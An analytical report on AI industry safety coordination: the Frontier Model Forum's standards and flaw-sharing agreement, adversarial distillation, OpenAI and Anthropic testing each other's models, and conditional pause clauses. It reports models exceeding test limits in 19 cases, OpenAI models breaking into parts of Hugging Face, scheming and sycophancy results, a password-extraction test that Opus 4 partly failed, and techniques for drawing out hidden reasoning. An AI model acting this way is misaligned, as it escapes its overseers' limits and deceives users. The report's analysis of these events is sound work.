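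There is little evidence that members adopted the tiers. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard with 28 criteria, was motivated by a "current lack of standardized reporting practices" for chemical and biological tests. It came out only five months after the tiers, and its criticism applies to the whole industry. Still, there would have been less need for another standard if all six members had already been reporting the same way. According to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), STREAM's developers also consulted frontier companies, so the industry was helping to shape two overlapping voluntary standards.

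### Vocabulary, advice and rules

The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists its output up to September 2026. The table sorts examples from that list, along with the conditions of membership, by what they require of members.

| Type | Examples | What a member must do |
|---|---|---|
| Shared vocabulary | The meaning of red-teaming (2023), how to measure training compute (2024), taxonomies of safety tests (2024) | Nothing |
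| Recommended practice | Basic security (2024), reporting tiers (2025), third-party assessments (2025), security for AI agents (2026) | Nothing |
| Binding rules | Published safety guidelines, a safety review process, three years of funding | Meet them to join |

None of the 23 briefs and reports seems to belong in the last row, and neither does the voluntary information sharing under the 2025 agreement.

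The Forum's work on capability thresholds has come closest to a common rule. A capability threshold is the level of a dangerous ability at which a company's safety framework requires stronger safeguards or a halt. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, which the Forum published in February 2025, compares several ways of setting thresholds and notes that companies most often based theirs on capabilities, but it does not propose a level.

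In May 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* reported "emerging industry consensus" on a core threshold for biology. A month later, its *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* still treated the choice of a baseline and the acceptable balance of risk and benefit as unsettled. Companies that shared a threshold could therefore still disagree about whether the same model had crossed it.

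A newer Forum product began with one member, Anthropic, which published a draft scale in July 2026 for rating jailbreaks that unlock a model's hacking abilities. The scale rated how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into a working attack, and how easily others could find it. In November, the Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* presented a scale with four very similar categories.

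A common scale would help companies compare findings and fix the worst problems first. The Forum is taking public comments until 21 December 2026 and plans to test whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings. Five of the six members, all except Meta, supplied supportive quotations for the announcement, but no member promised in it to use the scale.

### The AI Safety Fund

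The Forum's four founding companies and four philanthropic donors have funded the AI Safety Fund, which dates from October 2023. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page gives its size as "$10 million+", while the annual report gives $12 million. The first round of grants gave $4 million to 12 recipients. The second, awarded in November 2025, gave more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients, chosen from over 100 proposals, according to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The two rounds total about $9.2 million, slightly less than the "more than $10 million" that Meserole told Congress the Forum had allocated. Running costs or smaller grants may account for the difference.

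One grant funded the nonprofit SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about practical problems in virus research. Safety teams, regulators and academic researchers can use it. In the second round, Apollo Research received money to build monitors that detect scheming by AI agents, meaning the covert pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. Shared tests like SecureBio's are probably the Forum's most tangible contribution. If each company wrote its own tests, it could choose questions that made its model look safe, and outsiders could not compare results across companies.

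The fund has been slow, however. It called for proposals in late 2024 and made the second round of awards about a year later. It has also become less independent of the companies. The Meridian Institute, a separate organisation, ran the fund until June 2025, when the institute announced that it would close. The Forum has managed the fund directly since then, so the companies whose models this research examines now govern the body that awards the grants. Going by the $12 million figure, less than $3 million can be left, and the Forum intends it for narrowly defined projects on urgent problems.

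### Evidence of influence

The Forum's influence is most likely to show in safety frameworks. Only "a handful of firms" had one when the Forum published *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* in November 2024. By February 2026, every member had published a framework that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk, according to the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). In its annual report, the Forum claims "a key role in pioneering" these frameworks.

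But companies had also promised governments such frameworks at the Seoul summit in May 2024, the same month that Amazon and Meta joined the Forum. The Forum says the frameworks' core components are in line with the Seoul commitments. Any one of the summit, the prospect of regulation or the example of rivals could have led companies to write the same documents without the Forum. The members' higher scores in the study by Wang and colleagues don't settle whether the Forum made a difference either.

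Researchers could get better evidence by choosing a recommendation that appears in the Forum's guidance but not in the Seoul commitments or any law. They could then score members' reports from before and after the Forum published it, and compare them with xAI's. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* applies part of this method by comparing three model reports from spring 2025 with STREAM's criteria. Researchers could compare reports with the 11 items in the Forum's public tier in the same way.

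A change that went against a member's own interests would be better evidence of the Forum's influence than a change in format. For example, a member might publish an unflattering result or delay a launch and cite the Forum's guidance as the reason. Internal records showing that the company had planned to do otherwise would strengthen the evidence.

### Lobbying and enforcement

There is little evidence that the Forum lobbies in the legal sense. It has a policy against lobbying, and on its first tax return it declared that any lobbying it did was in-house and cost $2,000 or less. Its tax status as a trade association, 501(c)(6), does allow it to lobby, so critics might suspect that its real purpose is to fend off regulation.

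The Forum can still influence policy in other ways. Between September 2024 and March 2026, it submitted five comments to federal consultations. Meserole promised the House subcommittee not to advocate specific policy measures, but in the same testimony he advised policymakers to strengthen existing channels for sharing information instead of building new ones, and asked for clearer guidance on antitrust and export-control law. Both requests are reasonable and suit the members. On larger questions, the Forum would struggle to lobby for all six companies because their leaders disagree about how AI should be regulated.

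The lack of enforcement is a more serious weakness. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) compares the Forum with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the American nuclear industry's self-regulator, and concludes that the Forum "has a very long way to go" to match INPO. The paper bases its argument on free-riding. One developer's carelessness could cause a disaster that ruins the whole industry, but that developer would bear only part of the loss, so each company has reason to spend less on safety than the companies would collectively want. Guidance that a company can ignore doesn't change that incentive. The paper proposes compulsory insurance, with the insurer acting as the industry's regulator.

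*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for independent auditors with deep access to non-public information, so that the public does not have to rely on companies "grading their own homework". The paper objects to self-assessment in general, but its objection also applies to the Forum, whose members supply their own evidence when they join.

The Forum's defence is that sharing information requires trust. Meserole told Congress that the industry needs "trusted and credible channels" for sharing information about capabilities and risks with the public and policymakers. The same applies between rivals. A company that finds a flaw in its model will describe it frankly to competitors' engineers only if it trusts them to keep the details private and not use them against it. If the Forum could fine or expel members for what it learned, they might tell it less.

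INPO partly answers this, because it inspects plants in confidence and still puts pressure on weak operators. But nuclear operators rarely compete for the same customers, so they have less to lose than AI developers do by opening up to one another. Confidentiality also makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the Forum's work is useful. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) found "very few public details" about how members share information.

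### Where the Forum stands on pace

The Forum appears never to have taken a position on how fast AI should advance. Its three mandates are to identify best practices, advance the science of safety, and help people share information. No title on its publications list concerns the speed of development. In the annual report for 2025, Meserole treated acceleration as a given and as a reason for companies to work together more closely. Six months later, Meserole told Congress that the latest models' hacking abilities followed a longstanding trend and should not have come as a surprise, but did not address whether the trend should slow.

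Some of the Forum's technical work could still be useful for an agreement on pace. For example, companies that wanted to limit the size of training runs would need a common way to measure computing power, and the Forum published a brief on that in May 2024. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each have a seat on the Forum's board, but Stan reported that they chose to design a separate organisation when they began planning their standards authority.

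## How the companies share information about threats and flaws

The Frontier Model Forum's members signed an agreement in March 2025 that lets them tell one another about attacks on their models, flaws they find and dangerous abilities their models develop. The Forum reports that the exchange has improved safety at member companies, but it has published no figures that would let outsiders check this claim.

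### What members may share, and with whom

The Forum spent about a year preparing the agreement with its members' experts and lawyers. It also tried out the idea on findings that members were publishing anyway, including several jailbreaks from Anthropic and OpenAI's reports on threats, by helping to notify the right researchers at other companies. The Frontier Model Forum limits sharing to three categories:

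- Vulnerabilities: flaws that could compromise a model's safety, security or intended function. Examples are jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material in the data a model learns from.
- Threats: attempts to get into a model without permission or to manipulate it. Members can share who the attackers may be, how they operate and what technical traces they leave.
- Capabilities of concern: abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to develop a biological weapon, attacking computer networks or acting autonomously.

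The Forum describes the scope as narrow, emphasizing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced hacking. It probably excludes discrimination, breaches of users' privacy and most of what companies need to know to coordinate the pace of AI development. None of the three categories explicitly covers the size or start date of a company's next training run, or the planned release of the model.

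Only the Forum's six members may receive what the others share, which excludes SpaceX, Nvidia, governments and universities. Members can still approach the government separately, and Meserole told Congress that many frontier developers have their own voluntary arrangements for doing so. In February 2026 the Forum announced that it would try sharing with companies outside its membership, beginning with other frontier developers. It was still working on this in May.

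Members also accept limits on how they use the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all related to safety or security. A company that learns of a jailbreak from a rival may test its own model against it, generate training examples to fix the same weakness, or prepare for an attack. The list does not include making a product more capable or winning the rival's customers.

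These limits help with antitrust law as well as confidentiality. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* warns that competitors who exchange sensitive commercial information can end up colluding even without a formal agreement. Lawyers can more easily defend an exchange with a narrow subject and purpose. The Forum says its legal and technical systems protect intellectual property and keep the exchange within antitrust law, but it has not explained how they work. Its brief also describes no way of checking how recipients use what they learn. For example, an engineer who hears that a rival's model is unusually good at finding software flaws can't easily forget it when planning the next product.

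### One flaw, from discovery to a rival's fix

Suppose testers at company A, a Forum member, find that wording requests a certain way gets its model to help with a dangerous experiment. Company B, another member, sells a model that may have the same weakness. The table shows how information about the flaw would get from A to B, and separates what the Forum has documented from what is inferred.

| Step | What happens | Basis |
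|---|---|---|
| Discovery | A's testers find the wording and confirm that it works. | Inferred |
| Sorting | A checks that the flaw fits one of the three categories. | The Forum documents the requirement; that A does the checking is inferred |
| Decision | A chooses whether and when to tell the other members. | Documented as voluntary; the timing is inferred |
| Delivery | A sends the details through the Forum's confidential system. | Documented in outline only |
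| Testing | B tries the wording on its own model. | Documented as a permitted use; that B does so is inferred |
| Repair | B trains its model to refuse such requests, or adds a filter. | Documented as a permitted use; the Forum reports improvements but gives no example |
| Follow-up | B tells A whether the flaw affected its model and whether the repair worked. | Inferred; the Forum describes no such step |

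Company A has good reasons to warn company B about a flaw that affects both their models. Attackers who succeed with one company's model will probably try the same trick on others, and a disaster involving any of them could hurt the whole industry. A may also hope that B will share warnings in return. A gives up little by sharing, because customers are unlikely to choose between the two models based on one obscure flaw that both companies can fix.

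The decision to share is the weakest point. Company A might reasonably want to fix its own model before describing the flaw to five competitors, but Company B's model would stay exposed in the meantime. The Forum has published no deadline for passing on a flaw, so A could wait a week or six months without breaking any known rule. If B never reports back, the Forum can't tell whether the warning helped.

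### What the Forum says members have shared

On 16 February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared information covered by the agreement, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop material on dual-use prompts, which could come from either a legitimate researcher or an attacker. The material included advice on how models should respond and sets of test questions about biology and hacking.

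In May the Forum called the first year's results "promising" and said that shared information had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies, but it did not describe any of them. Neither publication gives the number of reports, the time companies took to respond, the members that contributed or any incident that a warning prevented. The statements are consistent with anything from six companies exchanging findings every week to two companies exchanging a handful in a year.

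Some of this secrecy is necessary because describing an unfixed jailbreak would help attackers. But the Forum could publish an annual count of reports in each category and the typical time between a warning and a repair. Neither would help attackers or require naming a company. The Forum has promised to share more lessons from the scheme.

Companies have disclosed more detail about warnings that reached them by other routes. OpenAI reported that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, contacted it on 3 August 2026 about a hacking evaluation that had begun nine days earlier, on 25 July. Models from OpenAI and another laboratory had gone beyond the limits of the test in 19 cases, two of which involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The episode shows that an outside evaluator can find problems in two competitors' models at once without either company having to share information with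 the other.

Public disclosure can also reach people outside a members-only channel. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI's models broke into parts of the AI platform Hugging Face during testing in July 2026. OpenAI then published early findings "to help defenders understand what happened", as quoted by Common Dreams.

### Sharing, reporting and response

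The Forum's May 2026 brief distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. In information sharing, companies, researchers and governments continually exchange what they know to help prevent harm. In incident reporting, an organization formally notifies an authority of an event serious enough to meet a set definition, usually because a law or order requires it. Incident response is the urgent work of containing the damage, which falls mainly to the company concerned.

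In the example above, A is sharing information when it warns B about the jailbreak. If a criminal then used the jailbreak to cause serious harm, and the law required notice by a deadline, A would have to file an incident report. Its response to the incident would include blocking the criminal's account and fixing the flaw. A company could do one of these well and neglect the others. As the Forum points out, a requirement to report incidents does not give anyone the ability to deal with them.

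The Frontier Model Forum has mostly confined itself to the first activity. In slides for a workshop at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, the Forum said it plays no part in mandatory incident reporting.

The brief mainly warns that companies will share less if sharing can trigger a legal duty to report, so it recommends voluntary channels for near misses and other minor events. This is a sensible way to encourage frankness, and near misses are valuable because they reveal a weakness before it hurts anyone. It also suits the members, because a regulator who sees only the serious incidents would have trouble noticing that a company had come close to disaster several times, and the competitors who knew would have promised to keep it confidential.

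Companies also worry about what happens to information they give the government. Meserole asked Congress to clarify when officials might have to make such information public. Without that clarification, a company may decide that sharing information with its rivals is safer than giving it to the government.

### Sharing information about copied models

On 6 April 2026 Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were using the Forum to detect attempts to copy their models through distillation. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong "teacher" model and trains a cheaper "student" model to imitate the answers. Companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller versions. The Forum calls it adversarial distillation when outsiders do it covertly, often in breach of the teacher model's terms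 of use.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) explains that copiers especially want a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers. Companies usually hide the full reasoning, so copiers try to draw it out. They may ask the model to show its work on hard science problems or to correct reasoning they supply. They can also have the model grade an answer and explain the grade, which reveals how it tells good work from bad.

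Honest customers also do all of these things, so a single company may struggle to tell a copier from a university department. Sharing information probably helps, because a copier is likely to use several American companies' models and leave similar traces at each. But if one company wrongly flags an account and the others act on the warning, an innocent business could lose access to all three.

The security argument for stopping copiers is sound. The copy picks up abilities from the original model but may learn little of its safety training, so it could help with a cyberattack that the original would refuse to assist. Meserole added that if the copier releases the copy openly, anyone can use those abilities without safeguards.

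The companies have an equally strong commercial reason to share information. US officials estimated that unauthorised distillation costs American laboratories billions of dollars in annual profit, according to an anonymous source cited by Bloomberg. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part in the information-sharing effort, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

The industry responded to this problem unusually fast. Meserole's testimony cites warnings about distillation that OpenAI and Google issued on 12 February 2026 and Anthropic on 23 February, the same day as the Forum's brief. Bloomberg reported the joint effort six weeks later. The government was also sympathetic. LawAI, a legal research institute, notes that the White House warned of "industrial-scale campaigns" by Chinese entities that April, and that a House committee advanced a bill against them. LawAI also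 cautions against assuming that distillation is a form of theft.

This is good evidence that rivals will share sensitive information when they face a common competitor, but weak evidence that they would make sacrifices to cooperate, as an agreement to slow development would require. All three companies gain if a copier fails, and none gains much by keeping quiet about one. The law may be unclear even for this kind of sharing, because Meserole asked Congress for guidance on distillation specifically.

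### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on models the other had already released. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes the two assessments as simultaneous, and both companies published their results that August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, which work through a problem before answering. Each company relaxed some of its models' safeguards to allow the tests.

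OpenAI (2025) describes one test in which the tester hides a password in a model's instructions, tells the model to keep it secret, and then tries to trick the model into revealing it. In one message, the tester asked for a poem whose first letters spelled out the password and added that the password was "not MUSHROOM". Opus 4 declined to reveal the password and wrote a poem about mushrooms. Both Claude models and o3 scored perfectly on this set. In a separate example, however, Opus 4 recognised an attack, reasoned that it should not reveal the password, and then included the password in its explanation.

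OpenAI's other results were mixed:

- Claude resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini, although in one scenario Claude matched o3 after OpenAI allowed for errors by its automatic grader.
- On difficult factual questions, the Claude models declined to answer as much as 70% of the time. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined less often but made up more answers.
- In tests for scheming, o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates. Opus 4 did worse when it was allowed to reason first.

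Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that Anthropic found o3 and o4-mini behaved much like its own models but worried that people could misuse GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Anthropic also saw some sycophancy, a tendency to flatter or agree with users, in every model except o3.

These results do not fairly rank the two companies. OpenAI's staff developed some of the trick conversations by attacking OpenAI's models, then replayed them word for word to Claude, which may have had different weak points. OpenAI warned against sweeping conclusions for this reason, and because it designed the tests to be harder than ordinary use.

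The exercise was more valuable as a check on what each company's own tests missed. Anthropic tested unusual situations that OpenAI's usual tests did not emphasise, such as those in which a model might act as a whistleblower. But OpenAI said the problems Anthropic found mostly matched its existing research priorities, and it did not identify any change it made because of them. The exercise could not have affected the launch of any model it covered, since all of them were already on sale. OpenAI released GPT-5, which Anthropic had not tested, before the results came out.

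A dispute over access soon showed that this kind of cooperation can be fragile. On 1 August 2025, Anthropic announced that it had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude because OpenAI's engineers had been using Anthropic's coding tool before the launch of GPT-5. Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using Claude to build competing products. OpenAI replied that the access allowed for standard comparisons and safety work (Crouse, 2025, *Claude API Controversy*).

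Zeff (2025) reported in *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* that the ban applied to a different OpenAI team. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, called it unrelated to the joint tests, and Nicholas Carlini, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wanted OpenAI's safety staff to keep their access. But a rival given access to look for flaws can also use it to study a product it wants to beat. Any larger programme of mutual testing would need either rules that separate safety testing from competitive research or a neutral tester.

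### Why companies share flaws and keep training plans secret

A training plan stays valuable for months, whereas a jailbreak loses most of its value once companies have fixed it. If OpenAI knew when Anthropic would finish its next model and what the model was likely to do, it could bring forward a launch, cut a price or copy a promising approach. Anthropic would get nothing comparable in return unless OpenAI were equally open, and even then the company that was further ahead would have more to lose.

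B can also check a jailbreak within minutes by trying it, but it has no similar test for A's statement that a training run will start in March. A might change its mind, or might have given a false date to make its rivals relax.

Antitrust law encourages the same habits. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* suggests that sharing incident reports is unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns, but treats future prices and product strategies as sensitive. A lawyer who wants to protect the Forum from antitrust claims would therefore steer members away from discussing release dates. Unfortunately, companies that wanted to slow down together would have to discuss release dates early on.

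### Dangerous capabilities as an early warning

The third category in the March 2025 agreement is the most relevant to the pace of development. The leading developers are only months apart, so an ability that appears in one company's model will probably appear in the others' soon. A quick warning could give rivals and governments time to strengthen their defences, or to reconsider whether the next model should go ahead on schedule.

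*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposes a system in which whoever discovers a dangerous AI capability reports it to a coordinator, preferably inside the US government. The coordinator then passes the report to the agencies and companies best placed to respond. In the paper's hypothetical example, a developer tests a model partway through training and finds that it can break into critical infrastructure. The developer tells the coordinator and tightens its own security, and federal agencies use the model to find and repair weaknesses. An adversary builds a similar model a year later but achieves little with it.

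The example is optimistic because it assumes that the developer looks early, reports promptly and has a full year before anyone catches up. The Forum's agreement guarantees none of this. A company can legitimately wait to report a model's abilities until it releases the model, when everyone will learn of them anyway. The paper had already noted in 2024 that fear of leaks and uncertainty about antitrust law discouraged companies from sharing test results with one another.

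Some evidence suggests that the category has not worked as a warning for governments. In June 2026, more than a year after the agreement, Meserole told Congress that policymakers had relatively little awareness of how quickly AI's hacking abilities were advancing. Governments have the power to order a delay, but they were never on the list of recipients and were not receiving the reports. His testimony therefore doesn't show that members failed to warn each other.

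Public data can give some warning of advances in AI capabilities. Meserole cited researchers who forecast in early 2025, without confidential reports, that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, would rise from roughly 60% to 87% in about a year. Leading models were scoring around 80% at the start of 2026, and Anthropic's Mythos later reached 93%. However, published scores can't reveal that one company has an unreleased model far above the trend, which is when a warning would matter most.

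A warning could also backfire. If A tells B that A's unfinished model has become remarkably good at hacking, B learns that such a model is possible and that A is ahead. B might respond by improving its security or by speeding up its own training. The agreement's limits on use forbid B to exploit A's technical details, but B's managers may still feel that they have fallen behind.

The Forum's published examples also omit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. Of all the abilities the Forum could list, this one most directly affects the pace of AI development. The category may still cover it, since the list is only illustrative and includes model autonomy. If the Forum named it, members would at least know to report, for instance, a model that had begun to run most of a company's research.

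Reports would be useful for decisions about pace only if members made them while a model was still in training, within a fixed time of finding a dangerous ability, and by a common definition of what is dangerous. Members would also need to know how to respond. The nine permitted uses let a company revise its own safety policies after a warning, but none provides for a joint decision to delay a model. OpenAI's *AI policy window* calls for shared standards on "when development should slow or stop". Until companies have such standards, each company that receives a warning must decide alone whether the danger is serious enough to stop.

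## Promises to stop when a model becomes too dangerous

Most leading developers have promised to stop work on a model if they cannot make it safe enough. They made this promise jointly at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, but each company chose its own stopping point. Anthropic and OpenAI now have clauses that depend on what their rivals do, and these clauses can undo each other even when both companies follow their own rules.

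### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists nine American companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others are Cohere of Canada, Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung Electronics of South Korea, Zhipu.ai of China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

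Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024, archived by AGORA), each company must set thresholds at which the severe risks from a model, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". If a company has no safeguards that would bring the risks under its thresholds, it promises "not to develop or deploy" the model.

The promise covers development as well as release, so it affects the pace of AI development in a way that none of the 2023 White House commitments did. It also makes no exception for competition, so on a plain reading, a company would have to stop even if a rival had already launched an equally dangerous model.

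Each company sets its own thresholds, which weakens the promise. It can define them by what a model can do, by an estimate of risk or by the safeguards in place, and it takes advice from its home government only "as appropriate". It must explain its choice and give examples of intolerable situations, but nobody has to approve the thresholds. A company could set a threshold too high for any model to reach. It could also raise the threshold when a model came close, since the text allows companies to change their approach if they publish their reasons.

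Companies must always assess a model's risks before release, but they need to do so before and during training only where they think it appropriate. A company that tests only finished models might therefore learn too late that it should not have trained one of them.

The signatories also reaffirmed a list of existing practices that closely follows the eight White House commitments, so xAI made much the same promises a year after the other American developers.

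Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, welcomed the commitment to halt dangerous models, but said in the government's announcement that regulation would have to accompany it. Dan Hendrycks, then a safety adviser to xAI, thought the agreement would help lay the foundation for national laws.

### From a joint promise to separate frameworks

The companies agreed to publish their safety frameworks before the next summit, in France in early 2025. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tracks these frameworks. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve companies with a published policy in December 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

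Many months after the deadline, only ten of the sixteen original signatories are on METR's list. IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu are missing. Some of them may have published something that METR did not count, or may have thought they had no frontier model to write about. Still, the leading American developers published the documents they had promised, and anyone can check that they did.

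The policies have a similar design. When METR first compared them in August 2024, every policy it studied set thresholds for model capabilities, such as helping with biological weapons, conducting cyberattacks or automating AI research. The companies also committed to testing whether their models were approaching those thresholds.

Some of this similarity comes from copying. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says in footnotes that its criteria for choosing which dangers to track come partly from Meta's framework, and that two of OpenAI's internal reports parallel Anthropic's. Rivals can evidently learn from each other's published rules without any agreement. But rules with a common format can still set different stopping points, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's do.

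| | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a halt | A model that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research, in two situations that depend on rivals | A "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, hacking or AI self-improvement |
| Training or release | Both | Both at the Critical level; release at the lower "High" level |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and a trust | OpenAI's leadership, on the advice of an internal safety group |
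| If a rival goes ahead | No promise to delay if the rival's safeguards are weak | OpenAI may lower its own safeguards, under conditions |

Both companies worry about recursive self-improvement but measure it differently. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. A model also crosses it if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automated research, and looks likely to accelerate further.

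Anthropic illustrates the doubling with a year in which developers use three times as much computing power and make their methods three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. At double speed, the company would make two years of such progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it produces a full generation of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. A research agent better than any human scientist would also reach that level. If automation caused AI progress to settle at three times its earlier speed, Anthropic's speed test would probably be met and OpenAI's would not. Anthropic could then be considering a halt while OpenAI trained its next model.

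Anthropic's July revision made its speed test harder to meet. The test is not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be far slower without AI tools. Anthropic reasons that such a trend is more likely to continue than to accelerate. It intends the threshold to catch the start of a runaway process, which it admits has been difficult to define.

At both OpenAI and Anthropic, the people who decide on a halt also run the business that a halt would hurt. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, makes recommendations that top management can reject, and a board committee oversees the decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's safety policy, have the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate.

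California and the European Union have since made parts of these promises law, mainly by requiring companies to document how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with those rules. It covers harms that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, while OpenAI's voluntary framework covers only those that cause thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses.

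### How rivals entered the rules

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The summary in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

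A clause added in OpenAI's April 2025 revision lets the company relax its requirements if another developer produces a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledge what it is doing, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

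Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause as soon as it appeared. The summary OpenAI published with the framework refers to a rival that "releases" a high-risk system, but the framework also covers a rival that only develops one. OpenAI could therefore, in principle, lower its safeguards because of a model that nobody outside the rival company can use.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it rewrote its policy as *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). That version has an appendix of commitments related to competitors, and the July version keeps one. The company now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations if others don't. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would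 set the pace". It added that this had not happened yet but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

The appendix covers three situations:

- Anthropic is clearly ahead. It has, or is about to have, a model past the automated-research threshold, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will. It will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
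- Competitors are careful. Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that strong argument. It will match or exceed their protection, and delay if necessary.
- A competitor has found a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost. It will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

The list omits the case that worries people most, in which a competitor builds an equally powerful model and protects it badly. Anthropic does not promise to delay if this happens. If it goes ahead mainly because others already pose similar risks, it must publish its reasoning, compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what it did to warn the public. In that case, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has oversight duties under the policy, must also approve the risk report.

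Anthropic can still choose to stop in other cases. It added a statement saying so in April 2026, and the July version says it would "strongly consider" a pause even where no clause requires one. The company delayed a training run that November. But rivals can more easily base their plans on a promise to pause than on a statement that Anthropic would consider it.

Another good argument for the change is that an unconditional promise gives rivals no incentive to behave well, because they gain from Anthropic's pause either way. Under the second clause, Anthropic may be more cautious if a competitor improves its safeguards and can prove it.

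However, the new promise depends on information Anthropic often won't have. The company admits that in many cases it will not know whether a clause applies and will have to use its judgement. To be confident of its lead, it would need to know its rivals' training plans, which they keep secret. Because the leading developers are so close together, the first situation may also be rare and brief.

These clauses are hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise, which had no exception for rivals. Anthropic published its reasons for the change, as the Seoul text calls for. It can revise its policy again at short notice, since a new version may take effect the day it is published. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026.

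### How two reasonable clauses can undo each other

Suppose companies A and B each believe that a model able to automate AI research needs ten safeguards. Either would install all ten if it were the only developer. A, like Anthropic, has promised to delay such a model while A is clearly ahead. B has promised to install all ten but, like OpenAI, may accept fewer if a rival releases a comparable model with weaker safeguards.

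1. In January, A's model crosses the threshold. A has four safeguards ready and a lead of three months, so it holds the model back and works on the other six.
2. In April, B is about to finish a similar model. A has lost its lead, and its promise to delay has lapsed. It doesn't want to fall behind, so it releases the model with six safeguards.
3. In May, B's model crosses the threshold. B confirms that A has released a comparable model with only six safeguards. It decides that a second such model would add little to the danger, announces that it is relaxing its rules, and releases its own with seven.

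Both companies have kept their promises, but the public is now exposed to two models that neither company would have considered safe enough in January. A released its model early because B was close behind, and B then lowered its own standard in response to A's release. If B had been a year behind, A would have finished all ten safeguards, and B would have had no excuse to install fewer.

A's second clause might have prevented this. If A had had strong evidence in April that B would install all ten, A would have had to match B and could have held back its model. But B had not finished its model, and A could not see B's plans. If B had been able to prove its intentions reliably, the outcome would have been different without either company rewriting its policy.

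The condition that B must stay above A limits the damage. If both companies had OpenAI's clause, neither could use the other as a reason to relax first, because each could only drop to a level still higher than its rival's. But if a third company, C, has no such rule and releases a comparable model with two safeguards, A and B could each argue for going down to three or four. The least careful developer would then influence everyone's standards, which is the outcome Anthropic says it fears.

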